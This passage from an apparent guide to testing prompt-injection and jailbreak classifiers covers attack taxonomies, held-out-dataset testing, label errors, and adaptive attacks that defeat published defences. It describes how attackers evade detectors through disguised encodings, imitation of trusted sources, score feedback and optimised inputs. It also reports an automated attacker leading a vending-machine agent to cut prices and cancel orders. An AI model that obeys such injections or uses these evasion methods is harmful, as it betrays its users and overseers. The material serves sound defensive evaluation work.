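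A smaller test used real jailbreak prompts from public collections. The monitor detected 17 of 20 changes, including all ten with Llama Guard and seven of ten with a DeBERTa classifier, with an average delay of about 33 prompts. Detection may take longer in live traffic, because every prompt after the change in this test came from the jailbreak collection, and live traffic almost never changes so abruptly.

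The monitor detects attacks less reliably when they make up a smaller share of traffic. In a simulation, attacks had to be about 20% of the stream before it detected them at least 80% of the time, which is 4,000 times the rate of 1 in 20,000 in the invented day of traffic. Another method, which adds up small deviations over a long period, detected attacks at 4% of the stream, but it needed about 930 prompts and had inconsistent false-alarm results on mixed traffic. Monitoring each account separately might help, because most of one attacker's requests can be attacks even when the overall rate is tiny.

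The monitor relies on the classifier's scores, so its most serious weakness is against attacks that the classifier scores as harmless. Leong repeatedly fed the monitor 22 attacks optimised to fool the DeBERTa classifier. It missed them in 38 of 40 runs because they scored much like ordinary text.

Comparing the scores of two classifiers can partly cover this gap. Leong added Llama Guard as a second classifier and flagged inputs where the two scores differed widely. This caught 37 of 49 optimised attacks that the DeBERTa classifier had scored as safe. Random strings of the same length were flagged in only 6 of 49 cases, so the method was not just detecting gibberish. An attacker who can study both classifiers may still fool them together. In a separate experiment with two versions of the same model, an attacker with full access to both succeeded on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had originally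 flagged.

False alarms are another difficulty. The monitor raised one on 2% to 9.5% of streams of 500 harmless prompts, depending on the classifier. A product with a million requests a day handles 2,000 such streams, so at those rates its staff would investigate 40 to 190 false alarms daily. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from several sources, including code and creative writing, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the limit using similarly mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%, so owners should calibrate a monitor on the traffic their own product receives.

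### Turning incidents into tests

Every failure found in production should become a permanent test, so that a later update doesn't reintroduce it unnoticed. SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, a conference talk by Rajesh Khanna Bolloju, describes a system built around this idea. Rather than wait for real attacks, the developers have AI agents continually generate new ones and try them on the live classifier. They retrain the classifier on confirmed misses and on legitimate prompts that it wrongly blocked. A new version replaces the old one only if its true positive rate doesn't drop and its false alarms stay within a set limit.

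A developer who collects only missed attacks, and not wrongly blocked prompts, will push the classifier towards flagging more and more. The automation also creates work, because the agents produce large volumes of findings and someone has to check which are real failures before they enter the training data.

A fix can also be too narrow. If developers train a classifier on the exact attack from an incident and then test it on the same attack, it may do well only because it has memorised the example. They should keep some variants out of the training data and test the fix on those. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for the retrained Fable 5 classifier refers to the specific technique in Amazon's report, so it doesn't measure how often related techniques would get through.

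## Which attacks should the test contain?

The test needs many kinds of attack, including some from sources that the developer never used for training. Otherwise, testers can't tell whether a classifier recognises attacks in general or has just learned the particular attacks in the test. Testers also need to check that each example is an attack, and to avoid counting rewordings of one attack as separate attacks.

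### Kinds of attack

The table lists nine kinds of attack and a weakness that each can expose.

| Kind of attack | What happens | Weakness it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | A user tries to override an application's rules | The classifier may not know the rules, so it can't tell when a request breaks them |
| Indirect injection | An outsider plants an instruction in a web page, email or file | One hostile line can get lost among many harmless ones |
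| Injection in a tool result | The instruction arrives in the output of a tool that an AI agent has used | Tool output is full of code and data fields, and many classifiers learned from chat |
| Jailbreak | A user disguises a forbidden request, for example as fiction | The classifier may react to the harmless story and miss the request |
| Attack over several turns | A user spreads the request over a conversation | Each message looks harmless to a classifier that checks one at a time |
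| Attack in another language | The hostile text is not in English | The model may understand languages that the classifier barely knows |
| Altered encoding | The attacker writes in a code or with unusual characters | The model may be able to read text that the classifier can't |
| Long document | The hostile text sits somewhere in a long report or codebase | A classifier with a short reading window may cut the attack off or split it in two |
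| Image | A picture contains a written instruction | A classifier that accepts only text never receives it |

The kinds of attack overlap, and some weaknesses appear only when kinds are combined. A test for an assistant that reads email in any language needs indirect injections in several languages, and English injections plus French jailbreaks wouldn't cover that. A test for a support bot that accepts only text can omit the last row.

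Some classifiers can't process part of the test. Fomin left Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard out of the tests on tool results because their input formats have no place for the tool definitions. An owner should record such a gap as missing protection, since leaving the row blank makes the overall result look better than it is.

### How the attacks work

Injections that arrive by the same route, such as email, can work on the model in different ways. *SoK* sorts injections into six classes by how the text gets the model to comply. It compares 4,663 templates from thirteen public benchmarks with a sample of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adjust to its defences. The table gives the share of templates in each class, and the columns add up to more than 100% because an attack can belong to several classes.

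| What the text does | Public benchmarks | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Gives or changes an instruction | 99% | 99% |
| Imitates a trusted source, such as the system's own messages | 35% | 76% |
| Disguises its wording | 5% | 69% |
| Gives a reason to comply, such as urgency | 29% | 67% |
| Invents a situation or a role for the model | 14% | 4% |
| Dictates the form of the answer | 8% | 12% |

A classifier that can't read disguised text would do only slightly worse on the benchmarks but much worse against the competitors' attacks. But a test that copied the competition's mix of attacks would contain few invented situations, because the competitors rarely used them. They were all attacking one kind of email assistant, and attackers of other products may favor different attacks.

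Individual benchmarks are narrower still. According to *SoK*, four that researchers often use to evaluate defences for agents each cover only two to four of the six classes, and none includes an invented situation. The two benchmarks that cover all six classes with real injections have 154 and 20 templates. The survey recommends several distinct templates per class, with extra ones for classes underrepresented in public data. How common a class is in public data depends on what the dataset makers chose to write, so a rare class may still be dangerous.

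Leaving out a class can only make a classifier's worst result look better. Suppose a classifier catches 95%, 90% and 30% of the attacks in three classes. If the test omits the third, the lowest measured TPR is 90%. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, put this as an inequality:

lowest result over the classes tested ≥ lowest result over all classes

The two are equal only if the test includes the weakest class. Using a strong general-purpose attacker doesn't guarantee that. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one specific technique. The attacker apparently hadn't made full use of that technique when it was free to choose.

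### Why more examples don't replace new sources

Adding test examples from a source used in training makes the accuracy estimate more precise, but it doesn't show how well the classifier handles attacks from new sources. One of Fomin's datasets, Mosscap, consists of attempts to get a chatbot to reveal a password. A probe trained partly on Mosscap was right on 99.5% of 27,728 new examples from the same source, a sample so large that chance could hardly have affected the result. When Fomin trained the probe without any Mosscap data, it caught only 79.4% of the Mosscap attacks.

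New attackers write in their own style, about their own targets, and don't use the templates that a particular research group chose. A classifier's score on data from a new source is therefore a better guide to how it will handle these attackers than its score on more data from familiar sources.

### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

Ordinary cross-validation mixes all the available data and divides it into, say, five parts. The developer trains on four parts, tests on the fifth, and repeats until each part has served as the test. Every source appears on both sides of the split, so the classifier never meets an unfamiliar one. Leave-one-dataset-out testing splits the data by source instead:

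1. Gather datasets from sources that differ as much as possible, and merge any that are really the same.
2. Set one dataset aside and train a classifier on all the others.
3. Test that classifier on the dataset set aside.
4. Put the dataset back, set the next one aside and train a new classifier from scratch.
5. When every dataset has had its turn, look at the result for each one as well as the combined figure.

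Fomin applied this to 18 datasets with about 105,000 examples, 47% of them malicious. Two datasets contained attempts to extract the same password, so Fomin merged them, which left 17 rounds. For a probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, AUROC fell from 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation to 0.912. This means the chance that the probe ranks a random harmless text above a random attack rose from 0.4% to 8.8%, a factor of 22.

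For all four models in the main experiments, which had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, ordinary cross-validation gave an AUROC above 0.99 and overstated the held-out result by 8.0 to 16.5 points. Results on individual datasets varied far more. The probe on the Llama model caught 98.9% of the injections in InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool results, without having trained on any of them, but a probe on a small Qwen model caught none.

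Pooling may exaggerate the drop in AUROC a little, because the combined figure compares scores from 17 separately trained probes, and a score of 0.3 from one may not mean the same as 0.3 from another. But pooling can't explain the losses on single datasets such as InjecAgent.

### Learning the source instead of the attack

Fomin suspected that the probes do so much worse on new datasets because they partly learn to recognise where a text came from. In 11 of the 17 datasets, every example has the same label. One of the harmless sets is a collection of office emails from the company Enron. A probe that learns to recognise Enron emails can label all of them correctly without having learned anything about attacks.

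The Llama model's activations contain information about which dataset a text came from, which an attack probe could exploit. Fomin trained another classifier to guess the dataset using features computed from these activations, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. Fomin also checked the 50 features with the most weight in one version of the attack probe. For 14 of them, the weight fell by more than half, or changed sign, when a particular dataset was missing from the training data.

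None of this proves that recognising the source causes the gap. Deleting those 14 features changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Deleting the 16 activation directions that best identified the dataset lowered held-out accuracy by 1.75 points, while deleting random directions made almost no difference. Fomin interprets this to mean that the signs of an attack and the signs of its source partly overlap, which would make them hard to separate. The best of seven standard remedies gained only 0.7 points.

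Holding out one dataset isn't much of a test if a dataset from another publisher resembles it. When Fomin held out both collections of plainly worded harmful requests at once, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Developers should therefore hold out whole kinds of attack as well as single datasets. Holding out data also requires retraining the detector, so a company that buys a finished one can't use this method. The buyer's best substitute is to collect attacks from sources the developer is unlikely to have used.

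### How the mix of attacks decides the winner

Fomin also compared the Llama probe with released detectors, each time setting the probe's threshold to match the other detector's FPR. The table shows the share of attacks each caught.

| Kind of attack | Prompt Guard 2 (FPR 0.4%) | Probe (FPR 0.4%) | Llama Guard (FPR 3.0%) | Probe (FPR 3.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded harmful requests | 36.7% | 45.8% | 97.4% | 63.9% |
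| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 55.6% |
| Indirect injections | 37.3% | 20.5% | 27.4% | 60.4% |
| Attempts to extract hidden information | 100% | 11.5% | 15.2% | 54.1% |

According to the paper's introduction, the probe beats all its rivals on indirect injections at a matched FPR, but in these figures Prompt Guard 2 caught nearly twice as many as the probe. The probe beat Llama Guard on everything except harmful requests, which Llama Guard was trained to detect.

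Each detector would score best on some set of attacks. A test of harmful requests would favour Llama Guard, and a test of attempts to extract passwords would make Prompt Guard 2 look perfect. For an owner who wants to protect an email assistant, the relevant row is the one for indirect injections, where every detector in the table caught less than two thirds of the attacks.

### Confidence on unfamiliar attacks

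If a classifier's scores showed which inputs it couldn't classify reliably, its owner could send those inputs to a person or a more accurate model. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested whether scores show this, using ProtectAI's detector and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2.

Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 399 harmless prompts from an ordinary collection of direct injections. At that threshold, Biswas tested each detector on the 263 attacks in the same collection, 396 jailbreaks, and 210 injections inside emails and tables from BIPIA, a Microsoft benchmark. Sixty of the BIPIA injections inserted harmful content such as scams. The other 150 were "hijacks", which made the model do something harmless that the user hadn't asked for, such as answering in emoji. The table shows the share of attacks that each detector missed.

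| Detector | Direct injections | Harmful indirect injections | Indirect hijacks | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 54.8% | 65.0% | 69.3% | 13.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 53.2% | 21.7% | 69.3% | 1.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 83.7% | 90.0% | 96.7% | 8.3% |

The miss rate ranged from 1% to 97%, but the detectors' average confidence that a missed attack was harmless was always at least 99%. An attack was missed only if it scored below the detector's threshold, and the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, so this confidence could not have been lower than about 97%. Biswas acknowledges this and points out that the missed attacks averaged scores of roughly 0.001 to 0.007, well below the threshold in most cases. Sending borderline scores to a second check would therefore miss most of them.

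The hijacks also show that a high miss rate can result either from a classifier's inability to tell attacks from harmless documents or from a threshold that is too high. ProtectAI's detector had an AUROC of 0.424 on those documents, so it ranked attacks slightly worse than chance, and it flagged 39.7% of the harmless documents. No threshold can fix that, so the detector needs different training. Biswas also tried a general language model as a judge. It missed 80.5% of the hijacks at its fixed threshold, but its AUROC was 0.909, so it could tell most hijacks from harmless documents, and a lower threshold would have caught more of them.

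A controlled experiment by Biswas suggests that injections are harder to detect inside documents. ProtectAI's detector gave harmlessly worded hijack instructions an average score of 0.523 on their own and 0.070 inside a document. Testers should therefore put injections inside realistic documents, because testing the instruction alone can make a detector look much better than it is. Biswas's documents all came from one benchmark. They were also short, with half of the inputs at 19 tokens or fewer and none over 206, so the results may not apply to long ones.

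### When thousands of attacks are one attack

Automated tools can produce thousands of attacks, but a large total can be misleading. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment by a team from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH. The team ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

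The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tried three new attacks on both copies. The copy trained on more attacks did worse. At worst, 19 of its 40 tasks were hijacked (47.5%), compared with 11 (27.5%) for the other copy. The sample is small, and the tasks were all chosen because simple attacks had already worked on them, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups.

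This is probably because a tool that finds a working trick keeps reusing it. Both tools had a check for variety, but it measured differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy it by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. The experiment involved training an agent rather than testing a classifier, but repetition distorts a test in a similar way.

Suppose a test has 1,000 attacks, of which 900 are variants of one template and the rest are 10 variants each of ten other templates. A classifier catches all 900 and, on average, 3 of the 10 variants of each other template. Its TPR is 93%, but that figure mostly measures whether it catches one template. If each template counts equally, the average is (100% + 10 × 30%) / 11, or about 36%.

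Counting distinct vulnerabilities can also reverse a comparison between testing methods. In results that Damianakis and Psounis describe from a system called ASPIRE, a search that kept refining whatever already worked succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. A search that kept trying new things succeeded only 40.0% of the time but found 81. Testers who want to know what to fix would choose the second search despite its lower success rate.

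Software that compares the text of two attacks finds obvious copies but misses attacks that use the same technique in different words. *SoK* reports that when a program grouped templates by similarity, it put only 0.3% of pairs with identical techniques from different benchmarks in the same group, compared with 15% of random pairs. The program was apparently responding to each benchmark's writing style, despite instructions to focus on technique. So somebody has to label attacks by technique before counting them.

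A few variants of each template show whether a small change of wording gets past the classifier. Further variants add little information, so testers would learn more from a different attack.

### Keeping training data out of the test

Near-copies of training examples can give away the answers to a test, so removing only exact copies isn't enough. If developers randomly assign 80% of the invented test's 900 variants to training, the other 180 will test little more than memory. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) avoids this by putting near-copies into "lineage groups" and keeping each group on one side of the split.

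Developers can also leak information by adjusting a classifier after seeing its test results. To prevent this, *From Detection to Decision* uses 2,000 examples to set the first detector's thresholds, another 1,000 to adjust the model that reviews doubtful cases, and 1,000 for a trial run. The researchers froze every setting before the final test on 47,611 new examples.

Some leaks are hard to spot by reading the data, so it helps to run checks that the classifier should fail. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) evaluated their own company's detector on 12,111 examples from 16 public benchmarks. They searched for near-duplicates across sources, held out whole datasets, and included a random-label control, in which the developer shuffles the labels and trains again. A classifier can't learn anything real from random labels, so if it still beats chance, something in the procedure is leaking.

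Buyers of a released detector may not be able to find out what was in its training data, so it is safer for them to test it with attacks published after its release or with new ones that they write and keep private. Popular public tests also become less useful over time. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the commonly used robustness tests are already too easy for the company's latest models.

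### Is it really an attack?

Wrong labels can make a good classifier look bad. If 5% of the "attacks" in a test are harmless, a perfect classifier will have a measured TPR of 95%. A developer who lowers the threshold to catch the other 5% will make the classifier worse.

Biswas ran into this problem with BIPIA. Many of the "attacks" that the detectors missed with high confidence were ordinary instructions, such as a request to recommend a book. After Biswas removed those categories, the detectors still missed many attacks with high confidence in the remaining ones.

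Biswas may have drawn the line between harmless instructions and hijacks in the wrong place. If a stranger's email tells an assistant to recommend a certain book and the user only wanted a summary, that is a prompt injection under the usual definition, even if the book is harmless. Biswas also gives translating a response as an example of a harmless instruction, but includes a category of translation attacks among the hijacks. Labellers can't settle such cases from the words alone. They need to know what the user asked for and who wrote the instruction, so a test set should store both with each example.

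Labels also have to match what the classifier is meant to detect. Fomin's collection labels plainly worded harmful requests as malicious, and ProtectAI's detector caught none of them. That detector is meant to detect injections, and a plain harmful request isn't one. The 0% reflects the detector's scope, so averaging it into a score for injection detection would be unfair.

Language models can do much of the labelling if people check a sample. For *SoK*, a model had to quote the words that justified each label, and one of the researchers labelled 300 examples without seeing the model's labels. Agreement between the two was 0.97 for the six broad classes and 0.92 for the finer techniques, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

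Finally, an attempted attack may not work. Biswas tried the indirect injections on two small Qwen models, and they succeeded 41% of the time on one and 43% on the other. The injections that the detectors missed worked about as often as the ones they caught. Failed attempts still belong in the test because they may work on another model, but a separate label for whether each attack succeeded lets the owner see how many of the misses would have mattered.

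### Weighting by severity

A plain TPR counts a missed injection the same whether it inserts an unwanted advertisement or steals a customer list. To account for harm, testers can multiply the number of misses in each group by a weight. Here are invented results for two classifiers on 900 injections that insert advertisements and 100 that steal data.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
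| Advertisements missed | 18 | 135 |
| Data thefts missed | 20 | 5 |
| Total missed | 38 | 140 |
| Weighted total, if a theft counts 50 times as much | 1,018 | 385 |

Classifier A has a higher TPR than classifier B, at 96.2% against 86%, but it misses four times as many thefts. To choose between them, the owner only needs to decide whether a theft is more than 7.8 times as bad as an advertisement. Most owners would agree that it is, and for them B is the better classifier.

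An attack's weight should reflect the damage it would do, which has little to do with how reliably it works. In Biswas's tests, the only type of injection that succeeded every time made the model write in emoji. A severity-weighted total, like the traffic-weighted average, doesn't replace the separate results for each kind of attack.

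## How hard should testers try to defeat the classifier?

Testers should try at least as hard as the most capable attacker the owner wants to stop, and they should keep revising their attacks as they learn what the classifier misses. A fixed set of attacks can't adapt in this way, even if it is varied and comes from unfamiliar sources. How much effort is enough depends on what real attackers can find out about the classifier, how many tries they get and how much they can spend.

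### Why a fixed test measures yesterday's attacks

A static test set contains attacks written before the test, often to beat some other system, and the developer can keep retraining the classifier until it catches them. A real attacker starts with the finished classifier and looks for something that gets past it.

Suppose a classifier protects a model that must never explain magic tricks, and its test set contains 100 jailbreak attempts that ask for plays about retired magicians. The developer retrains the classifier until it flags all 100. A user who is refused such a play can then turn the magician into a museum guide and, if that fails, change the story again. The true positive rate (TPR) of 100% is accurate for the test set, but it doesn't measure how many rewrites the user will need to get past the classifier.

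In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested the same models against fixed and adaptive attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office and travel tasks and encounters injections in the content it reads. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini resisted the benchmark's standard injection in every scenario. An automated search that could revise its injections after each failure succeeded against the same model in 75% of the scenarios.

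The gap is smaller for newer models but hasn't disappeared. When OpenAI replayed the injections that people had written for a 2025 contest, its model GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, then wrote new injections for the same scenarios, and these succeeded almost 4% of the time.

A fixed test isn't always the easier one, though. OpenAI also collected injections that had often worked before and kept them out of GPT-5.6's training. The model resisted between just over half and 89% of them, depending on the group, although labeling errors may account for some of the failures. Fixed tests also take few resources to run and can be repeated, so they remain useful for checking updates.

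### What the tester may know

Whoever designs an adaptive test has to specify how much the tester can see. Nasr and colleagues distinguish the first three positions in the table. People who plant injections on the web are often in the fourth.

| What the tester sees | A real attacker in this position |
|---|---|
| The classifier's internals | Someone who has downloaded an open classifier or stolen a closed one |
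| Its scores | A customer of a detection service that returns a score with each answer |
| Only its decisions | A user who can tell when the product blocks a request |
| Nothing | The author of a web page who doesn't know which AI systems read it |

Seeing the classifier's scores helps an attacker a great deal. If a rewrite lowers an attack's score from 0.95 to 0.70, the classifier may still block it, but the attacker knows the change helped. An attacker who sees only that both versions were blocked can't tell. Owners therefore have a reason not to show scores to users, and a test is harder for the classifier when the tester sees scores, because most real attackers don't.

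An attacker can know how a classifier works without having a copy of it. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows its design but not the key. Security engineers have since applied this principle widely. Designs are hard to keep secret because staff change jobs, suppliers publish documentation, and patient attackers can infer a lot from a system's behaviour. An owner can replace a leaked key in minutes, but replacing a classifier that relied on secrecy takes much longer.

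A result from Nasr and colleagues suggests that keeping a defence secret may add little protection. MELON, a defence against injections, runs an agent a second time with a different request and checks whether it takes the same actions. It relies partly on the attacker not knowing about the second run. Against one Llama model, the automated search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without knowledge of the second run and in 95% with it. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers about every defence in the system.

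### What the tester may spend

The number of attempts is the easiest part of the budget to count, but it means little unless the tester can learn from them. OpenAI had a model either write each attack independently or revise its attack after seeing what had happened. With the same number of tries, revising worked better, and the advantage grew as the number of tries increased.

Attempts on a copy of the classifier count too. A product may suspend an account after five blocked requests, but this doesn't limit how many attacks someone can practise on a copy first. Anyone can download Prompt Guard or ProtectAI's detector and try attacks on it all week without the owner of a product that uses it knowing.

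Computing budgets vary widely. OpenAI used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, or about 80 years on a single Nvidia A100 chip. Few attackers could match that. Nasr and colleagues set a lower bar for judging a defence inadequate, arguing that if a cluster of GPUs can beat it in 24 hours, it isn't secure in the way that good encryption is.

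The rules also have to specify what the attacker can change. GPT-Red can edit one tool result or a few unimportant files, and automatic checks reject attacks that go further. Without such limits, a tester could succeed by rewriting parts of the system that no outsider can reach. Testers should count an attack on a classifier as a success only if it also works on the model behind the classifier, because the easiest way to get text past a classifier is to make the text harmless.

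The version they attack also matters. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, point out that testing an early version can reveal risks in time to fix them, but that later safeguards may make the findings obsolete. An owner who tests early should save enough budget to test the release version too.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

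Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%.

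Four of the 12 were security classifiers, each placed in front of an agent. The table shows results for the agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in one column, which used GPT-5 Mini. The search received each classifier's score and decision and had up to 800 attempts per scenario. The median number of attempts includes only scenarios in which the search succeeded.

| Classifier | Standard injection succeeded | Adaptive search succeeded | Median attempts | Agent's own tasks completed | Adaptive search succeeded, GPT-5 Mini |
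|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |

PIGuard is the clearest example of how a static test can mislead, since it stopped the standard injection every time and then failed in 71% of scenarios. Prompt Guard and Model Armor barely helped even against the standard injection, so a static test would have exposed them. PIGuard was also the hardest to beat, but the agent completed far fewer of its own tasks with it installed. ProtectAI's detector had the same drawback and gave less protection. With GPT-5 Mini it failed in 81% of scenarios, which is worse than using no classifier, but this is probably due to chance or to the researchers' decision to leave out some tasks that the detector made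 impossible.

These percentages give the share of scenarios in which the search found at least one injection that both got past the classifier and worked on the agent. They are not miss rates, because a classifier could catch hundreds of attempts in a scenario and still be counted as defeated if one succeeded. Nasr and colleagues conclude that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks but can't be relied on to stop determined ones. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office messages, so a classifier strict enough to catch them would also flag many legitimate messages.

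The team also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. Participants weren't told which defences they faced, but could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. They beat every challenge, though for a few the success rate rounds to 0.0% of submissions.

The success rate per submission was a poor guide to a defence's strength. With Prompt Guard in place, the rate ranged from 1% to 24% across six models, and for five of them it was higher than without the filter. A filter is unlikely to make attacks easier, so the difference probably comes from who took part and how hard they tried. Whether anyone succeeded, and after how many attempts, is more informative.

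### An attacker trained for the job

The search in those tests used a general-purpose language model. GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, was trained specifically to find attacks. It trained against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward when an injection worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing their task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. The training took about as much computing as the corresponding stage for one of OpenAI's recent commercial models.

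OpenAI then gave GPT-Red scenarios from the 2025 contest that it hadn't trained on, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human testers. Access to the target also mattered, not just training. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could query the target first. A developer who can't afford to train a specialist can therefore get a useful tester by giving a good general model repeated access to the classifier.

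GPT-Red also attacked a live agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation and then achieved all three of its goals on the real machine. It cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. The simulation closely matched the real system, which made it easier to transfer the attacks, but a determined attacker may be able to build a good copy.

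After GPT-Red's training ended, OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. The main version, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. However, GPT-Red had not trained against GPT-5.6, and a new attacker that did might do better. Indirect injections also remain harder to stop. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that they succeed 3.77% of the time against Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% of the time against two other versions, Terra and Luna.

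All these figures measure whether a model obeys an injection, not whether a security classifier detects it. OpenAI notes that its contest-style test leaves out the product's other protections, so real attackers would succeed less often. To test a classifier in the same way, a developer would put it in front of the model and reward the attacker only for injections that evade the classifier and make the model obey.

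GPT-Red has had less training on attacks spread over several turns, attacks in images, and jailbreaks. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026), human testers will keep covering the multi-turn and image attacks.

### People or machines?

People beat the automated attacker in Nasr and colleagues' comparison and lost badly in OpenAI's. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, Nasr and colleagues' contestants succeeded in 100% and the automated search in 69%. The two studies seem to count people differently, which explains part of the conflict. Nasr and colleagues treated the contestants as a team, so one success among hundreds of people was enough. OpenAI says it compared average success rates. Of the three people in Nasr and colleagues' study who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.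 The automated attackers also differed, and GPT-Red is much stronger than the search Nasr and colleagues used.

Human testing takes time to organise, and each additional attack takes about as much work as the last. Skilled people can be scarce, especially for less common languages. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), a study of Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, describes human testing as costly and hard to scale but still the best choice where culture and language matter. An automated tester may be expensive to train, but it can then run overnight against every new version of a classifier. A contest falls somewhere in between. The $20,000 in prizes is $500 per challenge, before the cost of running the event.

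Automated testers have tended to produce less variety. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that they often repeated known strategies or came up with new ones that didn't work. When early versions of GPT-Red trained against a single defender, they settled on a narrow group of attacks that beat it. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses helped. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends giving testers the same number of queries when comparing the range of weaknesses they find. People can also keep trying similar attacks, particularly if the rules reward it. Nasr and colleagues paid $200 for the shortest successful injection in each challenge, which gave contestants little reason to explore long ones.

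A machine is good at trying small variations until one works. Dylan Hunn, who helped create GPT-Red, calls it "very, very good at finding exactly what will work". But somebody else usually chooses its goal and setting, and OpenAI cautions that people may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss. Ahmad and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, where testers got past a filter on sexual content by describing things that merely look similar. GPT-Red has since found unexpected attacks too. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that it found injections that simulated agents copied into their own emails and files, much as a computer worm spreads.

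Testers often neglect languages other than English. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) neither trained nor tested its attacker specifically in other languages. It also used software to judge whether attacks had succeeded. This is a general weakness of automated testing, because an attacker that learns from an automatic judge may learn to fool it. One of Nasr and colleagues' attackers earned a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which showed nothing useful about the defence. For this reason, the team checked its successful attacks by hand.

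Human and automated testers work well in sequence. People look for new kinds of attack, software produces variations and tries them at scale, and people check a sample of the successful ones. Ahmad and colleagues describe OpenAI doing the first two steps in 2024. OpenAI reports that it still used prompts from human red teaming to test GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, two months after it announced GPT-Red.

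### Matching the effort to the threat

Few real attackers can see the classifier's scores and make 800 attempts. Khodayari and colleagues found that most injections on the web come from a few dozen templates. An owner could reasonably object that a test with a nearly unlimited attacker will fail every classifier, including ones that would stop almost all real attacks.

Nasr and colleagues answer that they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. That is a sensible standard for judging a claim to have solved prompt injection, but a product owner has a different decision to make and needs to know how hard the classifier is to break. The most useful result is therefore a curve showing how often attackers succeed as their effort grows. Here are invented results for two classifiers.

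| Attempts allowed per scenario | Scenarios lost by classifier A | Scenarios lost by classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 6% | 9% |
| 100 | 40% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 20% |

With one attempt, A looks five times as good as B, but with 1,000, A is almost useless and B still holds up in most scenarios. A single success rate would not show this difference. An owner who expects only careless, one-off attacks should choose A, while B is better against anyone prepared to spend a day on the problem.

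Some developers already publish parts of such a curve. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial digest of the safety report for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that single attempts against the model succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with about 18% for the older Claude Opus 4.6, and that Mythos Preview's rate stayed near zero at 100 attempts.

Whether a success rate counts attempts or scenarios matters as much as the number of attempts. Digital Applied's (2026) summary of Claude Fable 5's safety report gives a 0.41% success rate for adaptive injections against coding agents, with 200 attempts per scenario, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. If the 0.41% counts attempts, there were 0.8 successes per scenario on average, but if it counts scenarios, nearly all of them had no successes. Anyone who publishes a rate should say which unit it uses and what the attacker could see.

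How much effort testers should make depends on the harm a successful attack could do. A summariser that might show an unwanted advertisement needs to withstand only casual attempts. An assistant that can send a company's files to strangers would attract people willing to work for weeks, so its testers should have comparable time and skill. Because an easily copied bypass spreads quickly, testers should match the best attacker likely to share one rather than the average attacker.

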